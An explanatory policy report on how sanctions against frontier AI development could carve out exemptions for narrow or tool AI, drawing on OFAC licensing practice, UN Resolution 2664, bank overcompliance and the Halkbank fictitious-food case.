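# Exempting beneficial AI tools from sanctions on frontier AI development

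## How sanctions permit some trade, and what sanctions on frontier AI would prohibit

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions on trade, payments and property that one or more states impose on a foreign government, firm or person to change its conduct. Some proposals for an international halt on frontier AI would use sanctions against states and firms that keep building it. For example, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization, would let members impose trade and asset restrictions in response to an attempt to build AI smarter than humans, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Advocates of a ban often add that they would leave other AI alone. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls AI in general vital for defense, science and economic competitiveness. Sanctions with that aim would need permissions,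 which are rules that let some AI trade continue while the rest stops. No halt regime exists as of December 2026, but governments have long included permissions in other kinds of sanctions.

Suppose a hospital in a state that has joined the halt wants to subscribe to software that marks likely tumors on chest scans. The product it prefers comes from a firm in a state that stayed outside the agreement, where laboratories still train frontier models. Nobody could use the software to build a frontier model, but an ordinary asset freeze or trade ban would still block the subscription, because neither depends on what the software is for.

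### The parts of a sanctions program

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. An asset freeze, which OFAC calls blocking, prohibits anyone from dealing in a listed person's property or making funds or economic resources available to that person. The owner keeps title to the property, but nobody may transfer it, withdraw it or otherwise deal in it without OFAC's permission, and whoever holds it must report it within 10 business days. OFAC's definition of property includes intangible assets and future or contingent interests, so it would cover a software contract and next year's fee. If the hospital's vendor is on the list, the hospital's bank has to hold the payment.

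A trade ban applies to a place or a kind of commerce. The broadest US programs bar most exports and imports of goods, services and technology, and in October 2026 OFAC listed their targets as Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine. A ban that broad on a state that kept training frontier models would block the hospital's trade with its vendor, even if the vendor appeared on no list and had never trained a large model. OFAC restricts only certain categories of trade with Russia, and a halt regime could likewise restrict only AI services. That would allow trade in wheat and machine parts, but it would still cover the scan reader, which is an AI service.

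A freeze can also cover companies that are not on the list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, an entity is blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed laboratory holds 30 percent of the scan-reading firm and another holds 20 percent, the firm is frozen even if it is not listed. If they hold 29 and 20 percent, the rule does not block it. To apply the rule, the hospital would have to know who the vendor's shareholders are, and OFAC neither certifies that a firm is unlisted nor issues a "safe list" of acceptable ones. OFAC can also treat an entity as blocked when blocked persons own less than half of it. The law firm Davis Polk describes enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a US-based trust that OFAC treated as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, without owning half of it. Davis Polk sees those actions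 as in tension with the 50 Percent Rule. This matters for AI because large laboratories often take minority stakes in smaller companies, supply them with models, or do both.

Secondary sanctions penalize foreign parties for dealing with a sanctioned target, even where the dealing has no link to the sanctioning state. If a hospital in a country outside the halt paid a sanctioned company in its own currency through its own bank, the halt states could cut that bank off from their financial systems. By contrast, the US rule against foreigners causing a US person to violate sanctions applies only if a US person is involved in the transaction. OFAC's general position, subject to the details of each program, is that non-US persons do not risk sanctions for a transaction that a US person could carry out without a specific license. If a halt regime followed the same practice, a permission it wrote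 for its own hospitals could also protect the third-country hospital.

The United States used several of these measures together in an AI case in October 2026. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that the State Department acted against Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, whose founder, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. It also acted against the venture firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates for giving the start-up seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested and said it had no warning. The list entries for affiliates in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) block all their property and ban transactions with them, "except for the importation of goods". The entries also bar foreign exchange dealings and bank payments in which the affiliate has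 any interest, cap loans from US banks at $10 million in any 12 months, and forbid US persons to buy significant amounts of its shares or debt. On the same day, OFAC issued two general licenses, including one for winding down dealings with some of the newly blocked entities. The sanctions were imposed for theft, not for frontier development itself, but they are about the closest existing example of what a listed AI firm would face.

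### Exemptions, general licenses and specific licenses

An exemption places a kind of transaction outside the prohibition, so no one needs permission for it. Some US programs exempt personal communications, humanitarian donations, informational materials and travel. If a halt regime exempted diagnostic software, the hospital could just pay the vendor, but it would have to decide for itself whether its purchase met the legal definition of diagnostic software, and it would be liable for a mistake. US sanctions impose strict liability, so a party can violate them without intending to, according to Friling Law's *OFAC General vs. Specific Licenses Explained* (2026). Because nobody has to ask before using an exemption, officials may learn of an abuse only after the money or the software has moved.

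A general license is a published permission that anyone meeting its conditions may use without applying. To the hospital it feels much like an exemption, and the hospital and the bank that carries the payment bear the risk of misreading it in either case. The difference is that an agency can attach conditions to a license, such as an end date, a record-keeping requirement for the buyer, an exclusion of named vendors or a cap on the contract's value, and can rewrite the license when it finds a loophole. The power to rewrite would probably be valuable to a halt regime, since what counts as a modest AI system may change considerably from one year to the next.

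A specific license is written permission for one applicant to carry out a particular transaction or set of transactions. A hospital applying for one would describe the vendor, the software and the payment route, and the agency would decide on that case alone. The agency then bears most of the risk of misjudging whether the purchase should be allowed, provided the hospital told the truth and follows the license's terms. The hospital would have to wait for a decision without knowing what it will be. That may be acceptable for a single large purchase, but it would not be for thousands of clinics renewing small contracts. The agency would also need enough staff who can examine AI products to handle that many applications.

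Informal reassurance is a poor substitute for any of these. OFAC advises great care in relying on its past opinion letters, and it can change an unpublished interpretation without first telling the public. So a bank that wants certainty about a new kind of product has reason to wait for a published text.

### Frontier, narrow and tool AI

By early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed sanctions on foreign states or firms for developing frontier AI as such. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, names export controls and international agreements as the means of stopping development abroad. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026),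 would punish the copying of American models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Republicans hold the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new AI law as uncertain.

The scope of such sanctions therefore has to be inferred from definitions of frontier AI. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level, and the work of building more capable systems. Lawmakers tend to approximate it with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which training falls under the rules. According to The Standard, the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and would have a new cabinet secretary adjust the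 figure every year.

Narrow AI is built for one task or field, such as reading scans or forecasting weather. Tool AI answers or assists under human direction and does not pursue goals on its own. The first term describes the range of what a system can do, and the second describes how much it does without being told. A system can be either one without being the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

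An exemption for narrow AI would cover different systems than an exemption for tool AI. A program that trades wheat futures is narrow because it works only in that market, but it isn't a tool, because it buys and sells all day toward a profit target with nobody approving the orders. The narrow AI exemption would therefore cover it, and the tool AI exemption would not. A chat assistant that answers questions on tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar is too general for the narrow AI exemption, but it would qualify as a tool because it does nothing until someone types. That assistant might well run on a frontier model.

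The argument for a halt gives some reason to care about both autonomy and range. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* says the danger comes from systems that are no longer tools for people to use but agents with objectives of their own, which would favor a test based on autonomy. But autonomy is easy to add after the sale. A programmer can connect a chat assistant to a web browser, let it call itself in a loop and have something close to an agent by the end of the day, with no new training. It is harder to widen the range of a program trained only on X-rays. A permission that requires narrowness therefore looks harder to get around than one that requires only tool-like behavior, though it would exclude a lot of useful software, including most of what people now commonly call AI.

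Even the scan reader may not be a simple case. Its maker could have trained a small model from scratch on hospital images or further trained a frontier model on the same images, and a doctor using it would see no difference. The Standard reports that under the House bill's pause, no one could modify or fine-tune a covered system, so the second version would be illegal to make, however narrow its use. Sanctions that permitted "medical AI" regardless of the underlying model would allow its import. It is not obvious which rule is right. Buying the second version pays for frontier work, at least indirectly, but refusing it may mean giving up the better diagnosis. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favor of a treaty that might be enforced by sanctions, among other means, Scher (2025) acknowledges that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI activity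 is one of the hard parts of verification.

### Selling to a sanctioned state and buying from one

When a hospital buys from a state under sanctions, its money flows toward that state. If a firm in a halt state instead sells diagnostic software to a hospital in the sanctioned state, the firm gets the money and the sanctioned state gets the product. Officials then need to ask who the buyer really is and what else a buyer could do with the product. A finished scan reader offers little to a frontier laboratory, but a rack of processors sold to run it offers a good deal more.

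When the hospital is the buyer, the product falls under the halt state's own laws, and inspectors can examine it there. However, the seller could use the fee to fund frontier development, which is more likely if it also runs a frontier laboratory than if it makes only scan readers. A permission for purchases therefore has to include conditions on the seller, such as who owns it and whether it trains large models. A permission for sales can mostly omit these conditions.

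Existing permissions treat sales to sanctioned parties differently from purchases from them. The licenses that OFAC issued in December 2022 to carry out a UN humanitarian exemption, Security Council Resolution 2664, cover the provision of medical devices and software updates for them, but only for personal, non-commercial use, and OFAC guidance describes the recipients as individuals. These licenses are for supplying people under sanctions, whereas the hospital in the example is an institution buying from a sanctioned firm. The goods exception in the October 2026 action does apply to imports from the sanctioned firm by an American customer, but a hospital that downloads a program and pays for a year's service is not clearly importing a good. The list entries also don't repeat the exception in the line that bars bank payments, so it is unclear how an importer is supposed to pay.

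Some AI trade goes in both directions. If a hospital's scan-reading tool runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital sends the vendor images with every use and gets a diagnosis back. Those images may be useful as training data. If a license covered only the purchase of the tool, sending the images would be either forbidden or allowed without review, depending on how the ban was worded.

### Overcompliance and diversion

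Even when sanctions clearly permit a trade, banks or suppliers may refuse to handle it, which is called overcompliance. The hospital's bank might earn a few dollars on the transfer, but it would have to pay to trace the vendor's owners and could be penalized if it got the answer wrong. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake is no defense, and there is no list of safe vendors to consult. The sensible choice for the bank is to refuse the payment, and the hospital then goes without software it was legally allowed to buy.

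Diversion is the use of permitted goods, services or money for a prohibited purpose or person. The vendor might pass the hospital's fees to a parent company that trains frontier models. A clinic in the sanctioned state might order far more processors than its scanners need and give the surplus to an AI laboratory.

Adding conditions to a permission to prevent diversion usually makes overcompliance worse, because banks have more to check and more ways to be wrong. Removing conditions helps banks but also makes diversion easier, for example by a clinic with surplus processors. But a condition that a bank can verify in minutes is less of a burden than a vague one that requires a legal opinion, and may stop just as much diversion. For AI, much will depend on whether "narrow" can be defined in a way that banks can verify quickly.

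## The UN humanitarian exemption of 2022

In December 2022 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which allowed a defined set of aid organizations to make payments for humanitarian work that would otherwise be forbidden under any UN asset freeze. The Council had to decide how many conditions to attach to this permission. Its sanctions bind every UN member state, and in Yemen, Somalia or eastern Congo, an aid group may have to pay taxes or administrative fees to an armed group on the sanctions list before it can supply a clinic.

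Before then, each set of UN sanctions, or regime, had its own exceptions. The regimes for Somalia (from 2010), Afghanistan (from December 2021) and Haiti (from 2022) had standing exemptions for aid. Under other regimes, an organization generally needed permission case by case, often from the regime's sanctions committee, on which all 15 Council members sit. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) reports that under these rules banks and suppliers turned aid groups away to avoid fines, donors wrote burdensome reporting terms into their grants, and some aid groups stayed out of areas where they were legally free to work.

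### Who may act, and for what purpose

The operative paragraphs, which Konstandakis reprints in *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*, begin with the permission itself. It covers providing, processing or paying funds and other assets, and supplying goods and services, where these are necessary to deliver humanitarian assistance on time or to support "other activities that support basic human needs". Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh (2024), in *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures*, separate the provider, the conduct and the purpose, and a transaction has to qualify on each. The conduct can be almost any payment or delivery. The purpose is fairly open too, since the Council did not define basic human needs and noted in the preamble that they vary with the context. Most of the narrowing comes from the list of providers:

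- the UN, including its programs, funds, specialized agencies and related organizations;
- other international organizations;
- humanitarian organizations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the members of those organizations;
- non-governmental organizations with bilateral or multilateral funding that take part in a UN response plan, a UN appeal or one of the "clusters" through which the UN's humanitarian office coordinates aid.

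Their employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners also qualify, but only while they act in that role. A sanctions committee may add "appropriate others" for its own regime, but the list is otherwise closed. A charity outside the list gets no protection from the resolution, however useful its work. According to the UN's (2022) summary of the meeting, the United Arab Emirates' representative said that some genuine humanitarian organizations might be left out.

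A closed list is easier for banks to apply, because they can look up whether a charity takes part in a UN response plan instead of judging whether a particular village needs a water pump.

The Council also asked providers to use reasonable efforts to minimize any benefit to sanctioned persons, whether direct, indirect or through diversion. The Council "decides" that the transactions are lawful but only "requests" these efforts, and the permission does not expressly lapse if a provider's efforts fall short. Debarre distinguishes diversion, such as the theft of aid, from incidental benefits, such as taxes and administrative fees, which are predictable costs of operating in a place that a listed group controls. The resolution allows some incidental benefit because aid groups could not otherwise work in those places.

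Organizations can use the exemption without applying first or reporting each transaction afterwards. The UN Emergency Relief Coordinator, who leads the UN's humanitarian work, briefs each relevant committee once a year, which gives officials a fixed occasion to ask about abuse. The briefing covers the aid delivered, any available information on money reaching sanctioned persons, any diversion, the checks in place and the remaining obstacles. The Council asked aid providers to answer the coordinator's requests for information within 60 days. It also directed the committees to publish guidance for governments and to monitor how the exemption works.

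### Goods bans and aid to North Korea

The exemption in Resolution 2664 applies to asset freezes but not to arms embargoes, travel bans or bans on goods. The Council asked the Secretary-General to report within nine months on the unintended harm these other measures cause, and to recommend further standing exemptions.

This limit matters in North Korea, where UN sanctions ban the transfer of arms, fuel and other items. Aid packages have included some of the banned items, in.gr (2026) reported. UNICEF is an eligible provider under Resolution 2664, so it may make a payment that the asset freeze would otherwise forbid, but it still needs approval from the North Korea sanctions committee to ship a banned item. The UN also calls this approval an exemption, but it works like a specific license because the committee grants it to named projects on request. In June 2023, six months after Resolution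 2664, the committee published guidelines for obtaining such approvals, according to Debarre.

Citing one unnamed source, in.gr reported that on February 5, 2026, the committee approved 17 aid projects run by UNICEF, other international bodies and non-governmental organizations. The projects had been pending for at least seven months, since the first half of 2025. According to The Sun Malaysia, approval had to be unanimous, and the South Korean newspaper DongA Ilbo had reported that President Trump agreed to support it. If that account is right, the delay probably had more to do with relations between Washington and Pyongyang than with what the shipments contained.

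Sanctions on frontier AI could easily produce the same split. A halt regime might freeze the assets of a state's AI laboratories and also ban exports of advanced chips to that state. A clinic there that wanted an AI tool to read medical scans and a workstation to run it would then need two permissions, one for dealing with any frozen party and one for the hardware. If the exemption covered only the asset freeze, the supplier could accept the clinic's payment but could not deliver the workstation.

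### The two-year trial for ISIL and al-Qaida

Ireland and the United States led the negotiations on the resolution, which passed with 14 votes in favor, none against and an abstention by India. India's representative said that terrorist groups in her region, including some on the Council's list, had re-created themselves as humanitarian organizations to evade sanctions. She had wanted stricter reporting and a more active role for the UN team that monitors sanctions on the Islamic State (ISIL) and al-Qaida.

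China, France, Kenya and Russia had also raised concerns about that regime in particular, according to The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), which Debarre co-wrote. As a compromise, the Council applied the exemption to the ISIL and al-Qaida regime for only two years, and to the other regimes with no end date.

The time limit made the resolution easier to pass. But Debarre argues that the limit discouraged enforcement authorities, among others, from reworking their policies for a permission that might soon expire, and that it made long projects hard to plan. The sanctions regime covers groups in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and the Sahel, where many of the people who need aid live.

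On December 6, 2024, days before the limit ran out, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2761, which extended the exemption for ISIL and al-Qaida indefinitely. The Global Observatory reports that only Russia appeared to want another two-year limit. The skeptics did get some tighter wording, which says providers should use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to sanctioned persons, rather than only "minimize" them. The new resolution also mentions reported cases of non-profit organizations serving as fronts for ISIL and al-Qaida, and it adds the effect on aid recipients to the subjects of the annual briefing.

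### What governments and aid groups did with it

Resolution 2664 is legally binding, but it helps an aid group's bank only once the bank's government has written it into domestic rules. The United States (through the OFAC licenses of December 2022), the United Kingdom and the European Union did so within about two months, and Debarre reports that many other states followed. It is hard to count how many states have done so worldwide, because many countries, especially in the Global South, have no national law for carrying out UN sanctions.

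The EU went further than the resolution required. By November 2024 it had put humanitarian exemptions into 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes, and 31 of them repeated the UN wording exactly. The UK had not added a general humanitarian exemption to the sanctions it imposes on its own authority. Only six UN committees had published the guidance that the Council asked for, and Debarre lists eight regimes that still had none.

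Aid groups report improvements. One organization in Yemen got its blocked payments released by explaining the exemption to a bank's head of compliance, and another found it easier to sign up medicine suppliers and transporters. In eastern Congo, organizations could support health facilities in areas held by the M23, an armed group under UN sanctions. Some donors stopped demanding that aid groups screen the final recipients of aid against sanctions lists. Banks were less consistent. The Norwegian Refugee Council saw investigations of its payments fall by 40 percent in the months after the resolution, but by November 2023 it reported a sharp rise in overcompliance. Change may take a long time. One organization told a roundtable in 2024 that the Somalia exemption of 2010 had only recently changed how people behaved.

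Debarre found that aid groups, states and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence that the exemption led to diversion or to a significant rise in incidental benefits. This is encouraging, but the evidence has limits. Much of it comes from interviews and roundtables with aid groups, which want to keep the exemption, and the government of Ireland, which helped write the resolution, paid for the study. Aid groups also supply information for the coordinator's annual briefings. Debarre describes an earlier culture of "don't ask, don't tell" about benefits to listed groups, though she thinks legal clarity has made people more open. None of this evidence measures diversion before and after 2022. The sanctions experts' agreement carries more weight because they have less reason to defend the exemption. So does the December 2024 vote, in which states that had doubted the exemption accepted it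 without a time limit.

### Committees without chairs in 2026

Soon afterwards, the Council had trouble appointing chairs for its sanctions committees. Elected members usually chair them, and the Council agrees on the chairs each year as a package, so one disputed post can hold up all the others. The Council did not agree on the 2025 chairs until late May of that year. It had still not agreed on the 2026 chairs in August, the longest delay since records of these appointments began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026).

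The disputed post was the chair of the Iran committee. In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal that automatically restores earlier UN sanctions on Iran. China and Russia consider the move invalid and do not recognize the committee, while the United States, France, the United Kingdom and others insist on including it in the package. The dispute also left the committees for North Korea, Libya and Yemen without chairs. Elected members and the five countries about to join the Council protested jointly in August 2026, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

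Some work continued because the Council's president, who changes every month, took over the chairs' most urgent duties. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that presidents had generally processed requests for exemptions. The North Korea committee approved its 17 aid projects in a month that had begun without a chair. The same projects had waited through the second half of 2025, when Greece was in the chair. In this case, the unanimity rule seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the vacancy.

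Less urgent work suffered more. Committees could not receive briefings from UN agencies, or from their own experts between written reports. The relief coordinator's briefing on Resolution 2664 is due each November, so a committee still unable to receive briefings then would have missed its main chance to ask about diversion. Progress also depended heavily on which country held the presidency. China declined to circulate the Iran committee's report when it presided in May, and Colombia circulated it in June. By September the Iran committee had not met since its return a year earlier, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

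Throughout this period, an aid group in Yemen could keep relying on Resolution 2664 because it did not need a committee's approval to pay a fee to a listed person. A standing exemption still works when a committee is deadlocked, whereas case-by-case approval may not. However, a deadlocked committee is unlikely to keep the exemption up to date by adding providers or publishing new guidance.

That loss would probably matter more for AI than for aid, because a definition of modest AI goes out of date faster than a list of basic needs. If a halt regime left the definition to a committee and the committee deadlocked, the old text would stay in force. A fixed ceiling on computing power might then allow increasingly capable systems as training methods improved, while a fixed list of approved products would shut out harmless new ones. The drafters would have to choose in advance which error to accept,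 or assign updates to a body that no single member could block.

### Permission by type of actor

If the Security Council froze the assets of frontier AI developers, the exemption in Resolution 2664 would apply from the first day, because it covers all future Council asset freezes unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. UNICEF could then pay a listed laboratory for translation software that it needed in a refugee camp. The exemption would not cover the hospital that wants a scan reader, because an ordinary hospital in a halt state is not part of a UN relief operation. It also would not apply to sanctions that the halt states imposed under a separate treaty.

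A halt regime could include its own list of eligible actors, which might work reasonably well for buyers. Governments already license hospitals and accredit universities, so a bank could check a buyer's status much as it checks whether a charity is part of a UN response plan.

Sellers of AI tools are harder to exempt this way than aid organizations. The aid exemption depends on who acts and why, and an organization's place in a UN response plan is decent evidence of its purpose, because it is there to deliver relief. Most sellers of AI tools are companies, which have no comparable recognized status. A certificate of incorporation doesn't show whether a firm also trains large models, and a firm that makes only scan readers this year could start training such models next year under the same name. India's objection about groups posing as charities would apply with more force here, since anyone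 can register a company in a few days, while joining a UN response plan takes some record of relief work.

A road tax that an aid group pays to an armed group is also a by-product of delivering aid, which the aid group can try to keep small, whereas a listed developer receives the whole price when a hospital buys from it. Asking the hospital to make reasonable efforts to minimize that benefit would achieve little, because it could only haggle, buy less or buy from someone else. The safeguards would have to be conditions on the product and the seller, and a bank has no equivalent of a UN response plan where it could check those conditions.

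## US Treasury general licenses for food, medicine and aid

The United States carried out Resolution 2664 by adding four general licenses to its sanctions rules. OFAC announced them on December 20, 2022, eleven days after the Security Council vote. OFAC's *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023) reports that the agency amended more than 30 sanctions programs. Some of those programs, such as the one against drug traffickers, are unrelated to the UN, so the licenses apply more widely than the resolution required.

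### The four licenses

One license authorizes the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors and grantees, so an aid group can rely on it when spending a US grant. The license also covers money from other donors if the grant agreement counts it as part of the project's cost. Another license covers the official business of UN bodies, the World Bank and certain other international organizations.

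The license for non-governmental organizations (NGOs) is open to any NGO that is not itself blocked. OFAC's (2022) final rule requires the work to be noncommercial, to be designed to benefit civilians directly, and to fall into one of six categories: humanitarian projects, democracy building, education, noncommercial development, environmental protection, or disarmament and peacebuilding. The license authorizes whatever is "ordinarily incident and necessary" to that work. OFAC may issue specific licenses for other projects that benefit civilians, such as clearing landmines.

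The UN exemption protects only the aid groups on its closed list, but a small charity outside every UN response plan can still use the US license. The US license is more generous to charities but makes more work for banks, which have to judge whether a project is noncommercial and directly benefits civilians.

The US licenses are stricter about who receives the money. Those for NGOs and international organizations exclude any transfer of funds if the sender or bank knows, or has reason to know, that the intended beneficiary is blocked. The exceptions are taxes, fees, import duties, permits, licenses and public utility services. An aid group in Yemen could pay a port fee to a blocked authority but could not buy trucks from a blocked dealer. Resolution 2664 would let UNICEF buy translation software for a refugee camp from a listed AI laboratory, but the US license for international organizations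 would not authorize the payment.

### The medical-device clause

The fourth license covers food and other agricultural commodities, medicine, and medical devices, along with replacement parts, components and software updates for those devices. Suppliers may provide these items directly or through someone else, but only to individuals whose property is blocked and only "in quantities consistent with personal, non-commercial use". For example, a listed person with diabetes could receive an insulin pump, a new battery for it and a software update.

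OFAC took its definition of a medical device from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so suppliers and banks can use a category that health regulators already apply. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some scan-reading software as a medical device. A halt regime that borrowed this definition would therefore have a working test for that software, but not for translation or weather forecasting tools, which no comparable agency approves.

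The rule does not define a software update. This hardly matters for an insulin pump, whose software does the same job before and after an update. But the maker of an AI tool that reads medical scans could replace the small model inside it with a version of a frontier model and call that an update. An AI license with the same clause would probably need to require the updated product to meet every condition the original had to meet.

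The quantity limit also suits physical goods better than software. An official can tell a month's supply of pills from a warehouse full, but one copy of a diagnostic program might serve a single patient or a whole country. A software limit would have to apply to something else, such as users or scans per month.

Because a hospital is not an individual, it could not use this license even to receive a device. The license also does not excuse anyone from other laws, so a supplier might still need an export permit for the hardware.

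Older general licenses cover larger-scale commercial trade. A fact sheet from OFAC (2020) lists licenses for exporting agricultural commodities, medicine and medical devices to Iran, and the 2022 action left these in force. These licenses are therefore a better guide than the personal-use license to what happens when companies try to sell permitted goods to a heavily sanctioned country.

### What a bank has to check

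Suppose a charity asks its US bank to pay a trucking company in Yemen to deliver medicine. The bank has to consider whether the charity is blocked, whether the project fits one of the six categories and whether trucking is an ordinary part of it. It also has to consider whether the trucking company is on the sanctions list or is at least half owned by people who are. If the company is blocked, the bank cannot send the money, because a trucking bill is not a tax or any of the other permitted charges.

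The bank does not have to prove all this. OFAC says the bank may "reasonably rely" on the information available to it in the ordinary course of business, unless it knows or has reason to know that the transaction falls outside the license. The bank would not need to send an investigator to Yemen, but it could not ignore information in its own files that linked the trucking company to a blocked owner.

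OFAC also says in its guidance that an entity is not blocked merely because a listed individual commands or controls it. However, OFAC took a harder line in the enforcement actions over the trust that a blocked person could direct without owning half of it. OFAC adds that aid which unwittingly reaches members of a listed group in a dangerous and unstable place is "not a focus" of enforcement. That wording does not rule out enforcement, and OFAC describes the guidance as informational and without the force of law.

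Foreign banks have clearer guidance because OFAC's general assurance to non-US persons extends to the 2022 licenses. OFAC's *Do non-U.S. persons risk exposure to U.S. sanctions* explains how this works for Afghanistan. Under the counterterrorism order that applies there, secondary sanctions on a foreign bank depend on whether it handled a "significant" transaction, and OFAC does not count licensed activity as significant.

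OFAC is more guarded about commercial sales to Iran. It says that non-US sellers of food, medicine and medical devices "generally" do not risk secondary sanctions, but that the sales should not involve certain listed persons. A Geneva bank handling an order for cancer drugs would still have to identify the Iranian importer and the Iranian bank that is paying.

### Evidence that banks refuse permitted payments

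The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 18 American-funded aid projects in Syria, Somalia, Haiti and Kenya for *Humanitarian Assistance* (2018). The groups running seven of the projects reported banking problems such as delayed or refused transfers. One of the seven said the problems had harmed its project, and two more said they could. In their work worldwide over the previous five years, 15 of the 18 groups had faced such problems. GAO chose countries with high financial risk and did not draw a representative sample, so these figures don't show how common such problems are in aid work generally.

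GAO also reviewed about 1,300 reports that aid groups had sent to the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Few mentioned banking problems, and those gave too little detail to show how serious the problems were or where they came from. USAID generally required written reports only of problems that affected a project, so a charity that waited three weeks for a transfer without harm to its project did not have to report the delay. A halt regime that relied on hospitals to complain would probably undercount refusals in the same way.

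The evidence from Venezuela is more closely tied to sanctions. Welsh (2021), in *In Brief*, reported GAO's finding that all nine of USAID's partners inside the country had transactions rejected or delayed, or accounts closed, over concerns about US sanctions.

Enforcement against aid groups seems to be rare. In an interview study by Caritas (2023), most interviewees said that humanitarian organizations had seldom faced legal consequences for sanctions violations, although one organization reported a US investigation. Some banks, suppliers and donors had still stopped working with aid groups in sanctioned countries, while others demanded detailed information about staff and local partners. Banks may overestimate the danger, or there may be few violations to punish because everyone is so careful. Interviews with aid groups can't show which explanation is right.

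Some aid groups carry cash when banks refuse their payments, according to InterAction's *Fundamentals for U.S. Development & Humanitarian Assistance*. Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so a bank that refuses a payment to avoid any chance of diversion may make diversion more likely.

Banks have been at least as wary of commercial trade with Iran. In a 2022 report quoted in Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*, Erica Moret and Esfandyar Batmanghelidj wrote that many banks had "complete blanket bans" on Iranian trade, including trade in exempted goods. They attributed the bans to compliance costs and the risk of billion-dollar fines and reputational damage. A bank with such a ban doesn't examine the license, so clearer wording would help only if it persuaded the bank to drop the ban.

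The effect of these refusals on the supply of medicine is much harder to show. *Trump's sanctions, inflation and a collapsing economy leaves Iran's sick exposed* (Salem, Gharagozlou and Karimi, 2026) describes a woman in Tehran who had to try seven pharmacies to find the drug that keeps her kidneys from failing. It lists inflation and economic collapse as causes alongside sanctions, and Iran had also been at war with the United States and Israel earlier that year. To isolate the effect of bank refusals, a researcher would have to compare Iran's medicine imports with those of a country that had similar problems but no sanctions.

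Defenders of sanctions can argue that much of the shortfall has other causes. The US government says it does not use sanctions against genuine humanitarian trade and often excludes that trade from its sanctions programs, according to Devex's *EU aid official slams banks’ overzealous sanctions strategy*. CSIS's *Mitigating Financial Access Challenges* lists concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing alongside sanctions as reasons banks refuse nonprofit payments. GAO's 2018 sample supports the argument, since only one of its four countries, Syria, was under a broad US trade ban.

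Corruption may also account for some of the shortfall. Iran ranked 153rd of 180 countries on Transparency International's 2025 corruption index, according to Swissinfo's *The special relationship between Iran and Switzerland* (2026). Swissinfo's *Tehran remains cautious about Swiss humanitarian channel* reports that the US ambassador to Switzerland suggested in 2020 that the regime had embezzled earlier aid. A low rank does not show that anyone stole medicine, and the ambassador was promoting a new payment channel when he spoke. Theft inside Iran could explain why imported drugs fail to reach a pharmacy, but not directly why a European bank refuses to pay for drugs that have not yet left the factory. A corrupt market does give the bank more to worry about, though.

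The evidence makes it fairly clear that fear of sanctions leads banks to refuse permitted payments, but it does not show how much medicine goes undelivered as a result. With AI, money laundering might be less of an obstacle, because a country that builds frontier models is likely to have a large, modern banking system, but banks would still fear sanctions.

### Fictitious food at Halkbank

Banks have some reason to be suspicious of humanitarian trade, because people have faked it. The best-documented case involves Halkbank, a majority state-owned Turkish bank. Halkbank held accounts for Iran's central bank and national oil company, and US sanctions restricted what Iran could do with the oil money in them. Iran could still buy food and medicine under what prosecutors called the "humanitarian exception".

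Reza Zarrab, a gold trader with Turkish and Iranian citizenship, was a major client of the bank and later pleaded guilty to designing the scheme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the fictitious food trade worked roughly as follows:

1. Zarrab and his partners created false documents showing that Iranian customers were buying food or medicine.
2. Halkbank treated the purchases as falling under the exception and released Iranian oil money to pay for them.
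3. Nobody delivered any food or medicine, because the purchases had never taken place.
4. Front companies in Iran, Turkey and elsewhere made payments for Iran, and hid from US banks that the dollar transfers were on behalf of Iranian entities.

Prosecutors said that Halkbank illicitly moved about $20 billion. That total includes oil revenue converted into gold, so the amount disguised as food trade was smaller. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recounted the allegation that at least $1 billion passed through the United States.

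Treasury officials were in contact with Halkbank during these years, but senior bank officers misled them. The appeals court opinion in *United States v. Atilla* describes repeated lies by Mehmet Hakan Atilla, the bank's deputy general manager for international banking. The scheme ran from 2012 to 2016, according to the Wisconsin Project, a US group that tracks weapons proliferation. The US case began when American authorities arrested Zarrab in March 2016, and they arrested Atilla a year later. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2020), Zarrab agreed to cooperate and became one of the main witnesses at Atilla's trial, so much of the evidence came from an insider after the money had moved.

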